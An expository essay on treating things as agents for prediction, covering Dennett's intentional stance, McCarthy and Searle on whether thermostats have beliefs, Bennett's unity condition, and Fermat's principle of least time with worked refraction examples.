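# Agency, wanting and choice as tools of prediction

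## Predicting things by treating them as agents

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows this about Jay can predict that he will stay away from the party. The article adds that a friend who knows what you know about Jay can easily predict your prediction too.

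This forecast requires only a want, a belief, and the assumption that people generally act to get what they want, so nobody has to examine Jay's brain to make it. On the instrumental view, talk of wanting, believing and choosing is only a tool for predicting things, and it is a good tool if the predictions come true. The forecast may succeed whether or not anything inside Jay corresponds to the want or the belief. One may also try the tool on a cat, a machine or the weather, not just people, and see how well it predicts.

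The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) gave the view its best-known form, although he did not hold the purest version of it. He called the method the intentional stance and explained it by contrasting it with two more familiar ways of predicting things.

### Three stances toward an alarm clock

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett applies all three stances to an alarm clock. If someone drops the clock, it falls just as a stone would. Predicting this requires only the clock's mass and the law of gravity. It is an example of the physical stance, which means predicting what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics. The physical stance works on everything in principle, but it is often far too laborious to use, which is why nobody measures voltages to find out when a clock will ring.

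Suppose someone gives you a digital alarm clock of a make you have never seen. After looking at the buttons and the display, you are confident that a few presses will make it produce a loud noise some hours later. You do not know what kind of noise it will be or what is inside the case. You have only assumed that it is designed as an alarm clock and is in working order. Predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it will work as it was designed or evolved to work is called the design stance. It also applies to hearts and seeds. Farmers relied on what seeds do in the ground long before anyone understood the chemistry of growth.

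Taking the intentional stance means treating the alarm clock as a servant. You tell it when to wake you, it notices when the time has come, and it follows your instructions. Dennett concedes that something so simple doesn't need such a story, though he points out that adults explain alarm clocks to children in much this way. The stance is more useful for predicting complicated things.

Prediction becomes easier but riskier as one moves from physics to design to agency. The design stance adds to physics the assumption that the thing has a certain design and is not broken. The intentional stance also assumes, according to *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), that the design is optimal, so the thing will do whatever is most reasonable given its goals and information. Either assumption can fail. If someone pumps a clock full of liquid helium, we would need physics to predict what happens next,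 because neither the clock's design nor the goals we attribute to it would be any guide.

A person can choose whichever stance suits the task and switch between them without contradiction. In Dennett's 1971 example, someone might treat a chess computer as an agent when playing against it, as a design when improving its program, and as a physical object when repairing it.

### How the intentional stance produces a forecast

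Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

His paper of ten years earlier contains a simple application. A mouse sees a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. It ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are there, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive, so we predict that it will go right. We can make this prediction without knowing anything about the mouse's training or nervous system. Often the fourth step does not pick out a single action, and then the stance can only rule some actions out.

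The method depends mostly on the word "ought", which here means what would be rational or fitting for a thing in that position, not what would be moral. Dennett gives rules for working this out.

The rule for beliefs is to attribute to the system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. Being exposed to a fact is normally enough to know it. If a man stood by, awake and sighted, while someone loaded a gun, few people will believe him when he says he didn't know it was loaded. The truths must be relevant because a person in a crowded room could easily learn the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers but normally has no reason to. Dennett admits that the rule credits people with somewhat too much, because they forget things, and that it leaves out their false beliefs. Attributing a false belief therefore requires a special history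 of how it arose, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a false story because he correctly believes that Jones told it to him, is clever and had no wish to deceive him. Dennett guesses that such cases make up less than a tenth of anyone's beliefs.

The rule for desires is to attribute the ones the system ought to have. For people, the list begins with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain, which people want without needing a further reason. Two derived rules add desires for whatever the system believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends. Attributing a bizarre or self-destructive desire, like attributing a false belief, needs a special explanation.

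Only speech could give anyone grounds for attributing to a diner the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But speech also forces people to be more exact than they were before they spoke. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked "How many?" He thinks that people who attend only to such exact, spoken cases too readily conclude that beliefs and desires are like sentences stored in the head.

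The predictor starts by assuming that the agent is ideally rational, then revises downward. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes a contradiction, although in practice only the consequences that bear on its present situation matter. Some assumption of rationality is unavoidable, because if a mouse might draw any conclusion at all from seeing a cat, knowing what it sees and wants wouldn't rule out any behavior.

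When a prediction about someone fails, people generally revise the beliefs or desires they attributed to that person before they question the person's rationality. They suppose that the person had not heard, did not know English, or cared more about something else. Dennett describes this as a deeply entrenched habit. It is often sensible, but it is also a weakness, because the same action can fit many pairs of beliefs and desires. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect no rain, or he may like getting wet. With enough freedom to adjust both, a predictor can make almost any behaviour look rational after the event. Dennett acknowledges that attributions of belief and desire depend on each other, but he says they are constrained by the creature's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. Without those constraints,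 an attribution deserves credit only for predictions made before the event.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects to the assumption of rationality as an idealisation, because people do hold irrational beliefs and an account of what they ought to believe is little help with those. In *True Believers*, Dennett grants that irrationality raises difficult problems of interpretation, but he largely postpones them.

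### What "intentional" means

Philosophers use the word "intentional" more broadly than everyday English, where it means "done on purpose". Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define the philosophical sense as "aboutness". A belief can be about icebergs, for example, which are not themselves about anything. Medieval philosophers coined the term from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at. Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century and argued that aboutness separates the mental from the physical.

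Aboutness differs from ordinary relations. A person can want a two-ton diamond even if none has ever existed, but nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist. Aboutness also depends on how a thing is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, then anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler. But someone can think Jones is harmless without thinking the Mad Strangler is harmless.

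This second oddity affects prediction. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, a woman who does not know this and thinks Jones is harmless may open the door to him, though she would bolt it if she thought he was the Strangler. To predict what she will do, one has to know how she thinks of him, which one could not learn from even an exact description of the man.

### Instrumentalism, realism and Dennett's middle view

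Philosophers disagree about what follows when a forecast of this kind succeeds. A pure instrumentalist concludes only that the words were useful. On this view there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs or desires, and sentences about them offer as-if explanations, which describe a thing as behaving as if it had a goal without asserting that it has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) calls this "hard" instrumentalism and gives the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine as an example, with some reservations. Quine called the vocabulary of belief an "essentially dramatic" idiom, a phrase that *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* quotes from Dennett's sketch of this family of views.

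Realists about beliefs and desires hold that these are actual states of a system, so we can be right or wrong when we attribute them. Dennett compares the realist's question to whether a person has caught a virus. On this view, you either believe there is milk in the fridge or you don't, and if you do, your brain must be in some particular state that physiologists could in principle find, even if you lied about what you believed. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor worked out an especially explicit version, in which believing something means having a sentence with that content in an inner "language of thought", stored where the mind can use it to reason and decide what to do. One of his arguments is that anyone who can think that dogs are insipid and cats are resplendent can normally also think that cats are insipid and dogs are resplendent, as one would expect if thoughts have parts that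 the mind can rearrange.

Dennett held that to be a believer is just to be an intentional system, which he defined as anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many respects. This sounds like instrumentalism, but he also wrote that although "the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", the facts about how well it would work are perfectly objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a later statement of his position "soft" instrumentalism and compares beliefs to the equator. The equator is not a visible line on the ground, but it is still true that some countries lie on it.

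Dennett's emphasis changed over time. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and he dismissed the question of whether a chess computer really has beliefs. By 1981 he conceded that he had sometimes invited the interpretation that whether something has beliefs depends on the observer, but he rejected it.

The positions differ over Rudolfo, an imaginary alien described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like a human, although nobody knows what is inside his head. On Dennett's view, Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points, because attributing that belief to him works. A realist like Fodor would have to wait until somebody had looked inside Rudolfo's head before deciding whether he does. A pure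 instrumentalist would attribute the same belief as Dennett but deny that the attribution is literally true. All three could use the attribution to predict what Rudolfo will say about Sunday's game, so its predictive value can be tested before the dispute is settled.

*Unreal Beliefs* (Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, 2025) reports that hardly anyone now defends the radical claim that science will discard the concept of belief altogether. Doubters today tend to treat belief as a useful fiction, or to accept that beliefs exist but deny that they are fundamental to how the mind works.

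### Astrology and three questions

If success is an objective matter, even a very popular method of prediction can fail. Dennett's example is astrology, which uses a set of rules to derive a person's prospects from the date and hour of their birth. The procedure is definite and many people rely on it, but its forecasts come true only through luck or because they are so vague that almost any outcome would fit. Dennett imagines people on whom the method did work, who could be called "astrological systems". As far as anyone knows, no such people exist. If they did, we would want to know why the method worked on them, and even skilled astrologers might have no idea.

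We should ask the same three questions about any use of the intentional stance. The first is whether describing something as an agent predicts anything. A description predicts nothing if it would have fitted any outcome, or if someone tailored it to behaviour already known, as when Dennett credits a lectern with a desire to stay where it is.

A description in terms of goals may pass that test and still add nothing, so one must also ask whether it predicts better than the best available account of the same behaviour that mentions no goals. The philosopher Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, explains how it might. An animal may seek food in many different ways, each in response to different sensory cues. A physiologist who traced the mechanism behind each one would probably find nothing that these mechanisms share with one another but not with those behind the rest of the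 animal's behaviour. "It is looking for food" unites them and supports predictions that the separate mechanisms would not. Where a single mechanism accounts for everything the thing does, as in a simple thermostat, describing it as having a goal adds much less.

Finally, a good description should predict correctly under intervention, when someone deliberately changes something instead of only watching. Two accounts can make the same predictions until that happens. Suppose Jay has stayed at home every Friday this year. His friends think he likes parties and stays in only to avoid Sally, while a neighbour has noticed only the habit. They all predict that he will miss tonight's party. If the host then phones to tell Jay that Sally is not coming, his friends will expect him to turn up, but the neighbour has no reason to change the forecast. The friends would predict the same thing even if the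 host were lying, because their prediction depends on what Jay believes and not on where Sally is. The same kind of test counts against describing the alarm clock as a servant. A good servant who learned in the night that the railway had cancelled your train would let you sleep, but the clock will still ring at the hour you set, as the design stance predicts.

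## Lecterns, thermostats and lightning

Dennett shows that the intentional stance can predict the behaviour of even a lectern, which does nothing. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all else to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If predicting something this way is enough to make it an intentional system, then everything is one, and the term no longer distinguishes people and mice from lecterns.

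Dennett replies that the attribution gives us no new predictive power. Everyone in the room already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he picked a belief and a desire to match. He could as easily have said that it hates the place but believes the door is locked. Suppose two porters carry it into the corridor. A lectern that wanted to be at the centre of the world ought to try to get back, but this one stays in the corridor, so its interpreter has to add that it now believes the corridor is the centre. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, which calls this problem the "lectern objection", gives the slightly different reply that the physical stance predicts a lectern at least as well. That reply would still work against someone who had never seen a lectern and didn't know in advance what it would do.

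The objection also has a mathematical form. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, model a system as something that receives an input and produces an output at each moment. An observer invents a world for the system to believe in, which need not resemble the real one, and an event that counts as success. The observer may attribute that belief and goal to the system if its behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the invented world. They prove that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial.

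If a system never acts at random, its behaviour is the only optimal behaviour in an imagined world where doing anything else would make success permanently impossible. A lectern, for example, could be interpreted as believing that the slightest movement would ruin everything. Finding some beliefs and goals that would make a thing's behaviour optimal is therefore not enough to show that it is an agent. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an interpretation would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent, but their framework does not yet offer a way to rank one attribution above another. Interpretations built this way are also useless for prediction, because you have to know what the system does before you can describe the world that makes its behaviour optimal.

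A falling stone is a less trivial example than a lectern because it moves. If we suppose that it wants to reach the ground, we can predict that it will go down. But *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that this wish does not explain why the stone follows a parabola rather than some other curve. Newtonian physics does explain it. If we ignore air resistance, a stone thrown horizontally from a cliff at speed *v* travels *x* = *vt* outwards and falls ½*gt*² in time *t*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It has therefore fallen *gx*²/(2*v*²) when it is *x* away from the cliff, which is the equation of a parabola. At 10 metres per second from a 20-metre cliff, it lands about 20 metres out after about two seconds.

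One could say that the stone also wants to fall along a parabola, but one would first need Newtonian mechanics to work out that path. Attributing this wish to the stone can also give wrong predictions when conditions change. If there is a flat ledge halfway down, the stone may come to rest on it, even if rolling a few centimetres further would have taken it over the edge.

### A thermostat's rule and its goal

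Describing a thermostat as having a goal is more reasonable. Orseau and colleagues, whose paper calculates how probable it is that something is an agent, describe a thermostat in two ways. One is a reactive rule, "if temperature is below the command, start heating", where the "command" is the temperature someone has set. The other is a goal, "make sure the temperature is close to the command". The rule takes eight words and the goal nine, so they are about equally simple. For the stone, by contrast, the physics was simpler to use and more exact.

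John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, described the device more precisely in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and in between leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and only one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no opinion to it about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on.

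The rule predicts a little more than these beliefs do. Suppose the setting is 20 degrees and the room is at 20.5. The heat is still on if the room has been warming from 19, and off if it has been cooling from 21. In both cases the thermostat "believes" that the room is OK, so we can't predict from its belief and goal whether the heat is on.

The two descriptions give the same predictions about what happens when someone interferes with the thermometer. McCarthy (1980), *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, gives the example of telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy (1983) cites a manufacturer's instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that if you put the control on a radiator, it will "think" the entire room is hot and make your bed too cold. On a draughty window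 sill, it will make your bed too hot. These predictions about interventions are correct, and a customer can use them without knowing how the control works. The reactive rule gives the same predictions, provided that "temperature" means the temperature at the sensor.

If you disconnect the furnace on a winter evening, a person who wants a warm room will look for the fault, light a fire or borrow an electric heater. The thermostat will keep signalling to the disconnected furnace, as we would expect from the reactive rule. To predict this from the goal description, we have to add that the thermostat knows only one way to warm a room and cannot look for others, which makes the description longer than the rule.

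McCarthy describes a similar case in his own house, where each of the two floors had a thermostat controlling its flow of hot water and a third thermostat controlled the furnace. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the flow of water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck, and neither thermostat was mistaken. Until the plumber could replace the valve, the household switched the whole system off, let the house cool, and then let both floors warm up together. McCarthy notes that the system was physically capable of doing this by itself. But it did nothing to work around the stuck valve, and there was no reason to say that it knew the valve was stuck.

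Talking about beliefs still helped him during the search, because each belief he suspected was false pointed to a part worth checking. He would also say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because a repairer can then look for the fault beyond the thermostat.

### McCarthy and Searle on whether thermostats have beliefs

McCarthy chose the thermostat because a simple case makes it clear what ascribing a belief involves, and partly, he admits, to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. He does not claim that anyone needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate, he says, if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. It is most straightforward for machines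 whose workings we know, like thermostats, but most useful for things whose workings we know very incompletely.

He also proposes tests for a set of ascribed beliefs. The set should be as consistent as possible and include the obvious consequences of its beliefs. The beliefs should change in reasonable ways, for example in response to observations. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should prefer the smallest set that accounts for what the machine does. The thermostat's three beliefs pass these tests, although the thermostat does no reasoning.

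The preference for fewer beliefs excludes stones. A stone never changes or does anything, so we can account for it without ascribing any beliefs to it. The preference would exclude the lectern for the same reason, so it is a second answer to Dennett's problem. Complexity is not McCarthy's criterion, since he finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, which is more complex than a thermostat.

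McCarthy's strongest point in favour of ascribing beliefs to thermostats is that the same three beliefs fit different models, whether they measure temperature with a bending metal strip or an electronic sensor. Even so, he considers the intellectual benefit modest.

The American philosopher John Searle thought the idea that a thermostat could have beliefs was absurd. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) asks the reader to think hard for one minute about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He says that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He also argues that if thermostats had beliefs, the mind would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could no longer explain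 how the mind differs from thermostats and livers. He accepts that people say things like "The thermostat perceives changes in the temperature", but he regards this as metaphor. He thinks it comes naturally to us because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we describe them as if the purposes were theirs.

McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him, and that he had not said telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. He thought ascribing belief was useful only where it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, which is sometimes the case with thermostats. He compared including thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody would need a number system just to deal with empty sets and sets of one thing, but a theory of numbers without 0 and 1 would be awkward.

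Searle says himself that he starts from an assertion and did not set out to argue against McCarthy's claim. His objection is about what is inside the thermostat, not what it will do, and he could predict the candle's effect as confidently as McCarthy. An instrumentalist can therefore accept that the thermostat has nothing like a human belief inside it and still use the word "belief".

But McCarthy's definition of legitimacy is harder to satisfy than he suggests. If I tell you that your aunt thinks the room is too cold, you can expect her to put on a cardigan, close the window, complain or go home early, whereas if I tell you the same about a thermostat, you can only expect it to send one signal. The ascription doesn't seem to convey the same information in both cases. In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) uses a weaker standard, that it is a good idea to ascribe human characteristics to a machine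 when doing so lets us say something we couldn't say as conveniently in another way. Ascribing them to the electric blanket meets that standard, but shouting "This terminal hates me!" and hitting the terminal does not.

### Dennett's enriched thermostat

Dennett uses the thermostat to ask what a belief is about. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, including that the room is too cold, that the boiler is on, and that turning on the boiler will make the room warmer. He then takes most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If we connected the same control mechanism to other equipment, it could regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that the thermostat believes some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K to make the A more F. We say its beliefs are about a particular boiler only because the thermostat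 is attached to that boiler.

Next, Dennett gives the device more ways to learn about the temperature. He adds an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and some knowledge of geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. The eye has to be general-purpose and not just a detector of shivering objects, and making it so would require vast complications inside the device.

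He then has the thermostat also choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping around the doors. Its internal states now have more causes and effects. For example, the state we call "believing the room is too cold" can arise from a thermometer reading, a remark or an inference from the calendar, and it can lead the thermostat to buy something or inspect something as well as send a signal.

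These connections limit what the thermostat's states can be about. You could move the simple thermostat to a water tank, and nothing inside it would register the difference. The enriched one would see no people there, hear nobody talk about the cold, and order fuel that did nothing for the water level. It could not work there without being modified, so we can no longer interpret its beliefs as being about water levels. Its internal state would also change in response to the move, because it is sensitive to so much. Dennett thinks that if we keep adding connections, we eventually reach a system with only one practical interpretation, though others always remain possible in principle. We then say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

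The enriched device would also do better when someone interferes with the heating. If its usual dealer ran out of fuel, we could expect it to buy from another, because it wants the room warm and knows of other dealers. A list of reactive rules could cover this case too, but it would have to grow with every new sense and action, while the goal would stay the same length.

Dennett thinks a thermostat differs from us in degree, with no magic moment at which it turns into a genuine believer. But he thinks the differences are so great that understanding the inside of a thermostat tells us very little about the inside of a person.

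### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett agrees with much of this but would not attribute wants or beliefs to a simple thermostat. He asks why we should ever explain an animal's movements by what it wants, given that chemistry could in principle explain each of them more deeply and precisely. He says that Dennett sometimes answers that we often don't know the chemistry, and often sounds as if he is answering that we are free to look at things however we like, without justification. The second answer would let us attribute wants and beliefs to anything, including thermostats. Bennett's own answer is that wants and beliefs can unite behaviour that has no single mechanism behind it. He considers talk of wants and beliefs legitimate only where it does this, a requirement he calls the unity condition.

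He illustrates it with two animals. The first lives in water, and whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. This usually gets it food, but we gain nothing by saying that it wants food, because we can already describe everything it does with one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement.

The second case is an animal that seeks food by many means and in response to many cues. On each occasion, the animal can do something that will bring it food, and each of its movements results in its getting food. We cannot describe the class of occasions or the class of movements without mentioning getting food, and this entitles us to attribute to the animal wants and beliefs about food. We can then predict, for example, that it will go after a particular rabbit somehow.

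Animals make mistakes, so Bennett has to loosen the condition. An animal that eats flies may snap at a piece of bark about the size and shape of a fly. He therefore counts any situation that, to an animal with those senses, resembles one in which it could get food. The movement must then be one that would probably have brought food if the situation had been what it seemed.

The same method can help us decide which desire to attribute to an agent. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry and its companions climb a tree. The monkey may want them to believe a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them to climb. To support the first interpretation, we would need cases in which the cry leads them to do something other than climb that makes sense if a leopard is nearby.

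The simple thermostat fails the test for the same reason as the animal with the tentacles. Whenever it turns on the heat, the same kind of input has produced the same kind of output. Bennett suggests this may be why so many people feel it is just wrong to speak of a thermostat's thoughts and wants. Searle reacted the same way without giving a reason, and Bennett's suggestion supplies one. The condition is a matter of degree, but Bennett adds that some things do not meet it at all.

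As McCarthy might point out, the three beliefs do unite thermostats with different mechanisms, but "it turns the heat on when the room gets too cold" unites them equally well and mentions no beliefs. The enriched thermostat, by contrast, may respond to a shivering guest, a complaint or the date by ordering fuel or checking a draughty door. These responses have in common that they help to keep the room warm.

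### Cautious apple trees and lightning that takes the best path

Dennett extends the intentional stance to plants and even to the weather. He advises people who live where storms come late in spring to choose apple trees that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring", because the trees want to blossom in spring. A gardener can follow this advice without knowing any botany, but "plant varieties that blossom late" is shorter and leads to the same choice.

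The word "cautious" would mislead a gardener who relied on it for anything more. The tree will not wait longer the year after it loses a crop to frost, although a cautious person would. Apple buds also need a long period of cold before warmth can open them, so an unusually mild winter can delay the blossom. A gardener who took the word to mean that more warm weather always brings the blossom sooner would wrongly expect a tree kept in a heated greenhouse from autumn onwards to blossom very early.

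Dennett's other example comes from an electrician who was explaining how to protect an underground water pump from lightning. The electrician said that lightning always wants the best route into the earth but sometimes falls for a worse one, so the way to protect the pump is to give the lightning a better and more obvious route. This is good advice that a householder can follow without learning any electrical theory. Its prediction is also correct, because adding a good conductor in the right place does draw current away from the pump.

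Taken literally, however, it could make the householder overconfident. An agent that wants the best route takes only that route, but an electric current divides among all the paths open to it, with more flowing where it meets less opposition, so some may still reach the pump. Lightning also grows in steps, and the direction of each step depends on the electric field around its tip, not on a comparison of complete routes. It can therefore strike something that was not on the best route to the ground.

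If you remove one path to the ground, lightning may well take another, while a thermostat with a disconnected furnace does nothing new. Bennett's condition explains why this doesn't make lightning more of an agent than the thermostat. The same few facts about electric fields and conductors account for whichever path the lightning takes, so attributing to it a desire to reach the ground does not unite anything that physics had left separate. Getting round obstacles should therefore not be the only test of agency, since that test would rank lightning above the thermostat and a river above both.

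## Light that takes the quickest path

In 1662 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat argued that light travelling from one point to another takes the path that needs the least time. Light follows this rule, called Fermat's principle, closely enough for physicists to calculate with it, while lightning follows the best route only roughly. The principle sounds like a description of an agent trying to arrive quickly, and it gives the exact path, unlike the idea that a stone wants to reach the ground.

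In air alone, the quickest path for light is a straight line. Light travels more slowly in water, so its quickest path from air into water bends. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, borrows a comparison from the American physicist Richard Feynman. A lifeguard can run faster than she can swim, so she will reach a swimmer sooner if she runs further along the beach and swims a shorter distance than if she heads straight for the swimmer.

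### From least time to the law of refraction

Suppose a lamp hangs *a* metres above the surface of a pool and a coin lies *b* metres below it, *d* metres further along. The light enters the water *x* metres along from the point directly under the lamp. By Pythagoras, it travels √(*a*² + *x*²) metres in air and √(*b*² + (*d* − *x*)²) metres in water. Light is slower in water by a factor *n*, the refractive index, which is about 1.33. If we count time in units of how long light takes to cross one metre of air, the journey takes

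*T* = √(*a*² + *x*²) + *n*√(*b*² + (*d* − *x*)²).

At the quickest crossing point, a tiny shift in *x* makes no difference to *T*, to a first approximation. The derivative of *T* is therefore zero, which means that

*x*/√(*a*² + *x*²) = *n*(*d* − *x*)/√(*b*² + (*d* − *x*)²).

The fraction on the left is the sine of the angle α between the ray and the vertical in air. On the right, *n* multiplies the sine of the corresponding angle β in water. So sin α = *n* sin β, which is Snell's law of refraction.

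Suppose the lamp is 1 metre above the water and the coin is 1 metre below the surface, about 1.628 metres along. The light's path fits the law if it enters the water 1 metre along, at 45 degrees to the vertical in air and about 32 degrees in water. This path covers 1.414 metres of air and 1.181 metres of water, which takes 2.985 units of time. The straight line is shorter, at 2.579 metres instead of 2.595, but half of it is under water, so it takes 3.004 units. The bent path saves about two-thirds of one per cent of the time.

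Someone who knows the law of refraction can predict the bend from just the angle at which the light arrives, without mentioning time or aims. Fermat's principle requires more information, namely both ends of the path, but it also covers straight rays in air and the equal angles at which light meets and leaves a flat mirror. Bennett would count this wider coverage in the principle's favour, at least until somebody found a single mechanism behind all three effects.

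### The letters of 1662

René Descartes had published the law of refraction in 1637, deriving it by comparing light to a moving ball. He assumed that light passes more easily through dense materials such as water than through air. Fermat thought that this assumption offended common sense and that the proof was faulty.

The idea that light takes the easiest way was already old. Rashed (2019) recounts in *Fermat et le principe du moindre temps* that the mathematician Ibn al-Haytham, who died after 1040, used it to explain why light bends when it enters a denser material, but did not put it in mathematical form. Fermat did, using a method he had invented before calculus existed. He shifted the crossing point by a small distance *e*, treated the old and new travel times as equal, divided by *e*, and only then set *e* to zero.

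Fermat put off the calculation for years. In *Fermat a M. de*, a letter of 1664 to an unnamed correspondent, he explains that careful experiments had agreed with Descartes's law, so he seemed to be fighting nature as well as men. He hoped to find a slightly different law, too close to Descartes's for anyone to measure the difference. Instead he arrived at exactly the same law from the opposite assumption about the speed of light. He thought he had made a mistake and repeated the work several times, then concluded that Descartes's law was true but Descartes's proof was wrong. The two derivations still disagreed about speed, and in 1850 the French physicist Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as Fermat had assumed.

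Descartes was dead by 1662, but Claude Clerselier, who edited his letters, defended him in *Clerselier a Fermat*, a letter dated 6 May of that year. He objected that Fermat's principle was "moral", not physical, and so could not cause anything in nature. He held that a force, together with the state of the bodies it acts on, moves a ray. If the principle moved it, he argued, nature would have to know things, but nature acts "without foresight, without choice". He added that the principle would leave nature undecided between the bent path, which is quicker, and the straight one, which is shorter.

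Clerselier also argued that once the ray reaches the water, it could get to any point on a circle around it in the same time, so saving time does not favour any one of them. To turn towards the right point, the ray would have to remember where it had started and that it had orders to find the quickest way from there, which Clerselier called imaginary. He added that a ball shot at a slant into water bends the opposite way from light, so the principle does not hold for balls.

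He still praised Fermat's demonstration as the most ingenious he had seen. He ended by signing an "eternal peace", because Fermat and Descartes had reached the same truth.

Fermat replied on 21 May, in a letter that Agostini (2019) quotes. He said that more than ten years earlier he had believed refraction came down to this problem in geometry, and had been quite sure that solving it would give a different law from Descartes's. When he tried, he found exactly the same law. He wrote that if he had told a lie, it was like the famous lie in a poem by Torquato Tasso, where Tasso asks when the truth will ever be beautiful enough to be preferred to it. Fermat could not explain what turns the ray at the surface, and could defend his principle only as geometry.

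An instrumentalist could accept that reply, because the geometry gives the right angle. The question about time and length is also easy to answer, since light that took the shortest path would never bend on entering water. But Clerselier's point about memory is a good one. Either the ray somehow takes account of where it came from and where it will end up, or something at the surface turns it without reference to either.

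### The same path without a chooser

The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens proposed in 1678 that light is a wave, and that every point it reaches becomes the source of a new small wave. Physicists didn't see clearly until the nineteenth century that this explains Fermat's principle.

If light spreads from every point it reaches, some of it arrives at the coin through every part of the water's surface. Two contributions strengthen each other if their crests arrive together, and cancel if the crests of one arrive with the troughs of the other. Whether light from neighbouring paths adds up or cancels therefore depends on how much their travel times differ.

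In the example with the lamp and the coin, moving the crossing point 10 centimetres away from the quickest one adds about 0.006 units of time. Moving it 1 centimetre adds only about 0.00006, because near a minimum the delay grows with the square of the distance. Green light has a wavelength of about half a thousandth of a millimetre. All the paths that cross within about two-thirds of a millimetre of the quickest point arrive less than half a wave late, so they add up to a strong contribution. Near the point where the straight line crosses the surface, the travel time changes steadily with distance, so two paths little more than a thousandth of a millimetre apart arrive half a wave apart and cancel. Almost all the light that reaches the coin therefore arrives by paths very close to the quickest.

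Feynman, whom Glick quotes, asked how light could find the quickest path: "Does it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?" In the wave account, light does travel by the nearby paths, and their contributions add up without anything checking them.

Treating light as a wave also answers Clerselier's question about memory. When a long crest reaches the water at a slant, the end that enters first slows down first, so the crest swings round. In the time *t* that the crest takes to sweep along a length *L* of the surface, it advances *L* sin α in air, at the speed of light in air, and *L* sin β in water, at the lower speed. Dividing the first distance by the second gives sin α/sin β = *n*, the law of refraction again. The bend depends only on the slant of the crest and the two speeds, so the light needs no record of the lamp and no information about the coin. Clerselier was right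 to demand a cause that acts at the surface, although the one he took from Descartes was wrong.

### Where light does not behave like an agent in a hurry

So far the wave account and the talk of choosing the quickest path agree, but they make different predictions if you float a long, opaque board on the pool, 20 centimetres wide and centred on the point where the light crosses. The board leaves the coin in shadow, apart from a trace of light that spreads round the edges. The wave account explains this, because the paths just beyond the board mostly cancel one another, just as they did before the board was there. An agent in a hurry to reach the coin should instead go round the board, as a lifeguard would, since the detour adds only 0.006 units of time, or a fifth of one per cent.

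Even without an obstacle, light that reflects off a curved mirror may not take the quickest path. For example, a lamp and a camera could stand inside a hollow cylinder with a mirrored wall and a radius of 1 metre, on opposite sides of the central axis and half a metre from it. Light from the lamp can reach the camera by bouncing off the wall at a point equally far from both, along a path 2.236 metres long. A path that bounced 10 centimetres to one side would be 2.234 metres long, and one that bounced further round would be shorter still, so the light takes a path that is longer than its neighbours. The light also takes the direct path, which is 1 metre long, but an agent that wanted to arrive as soon as possible would take only that one.

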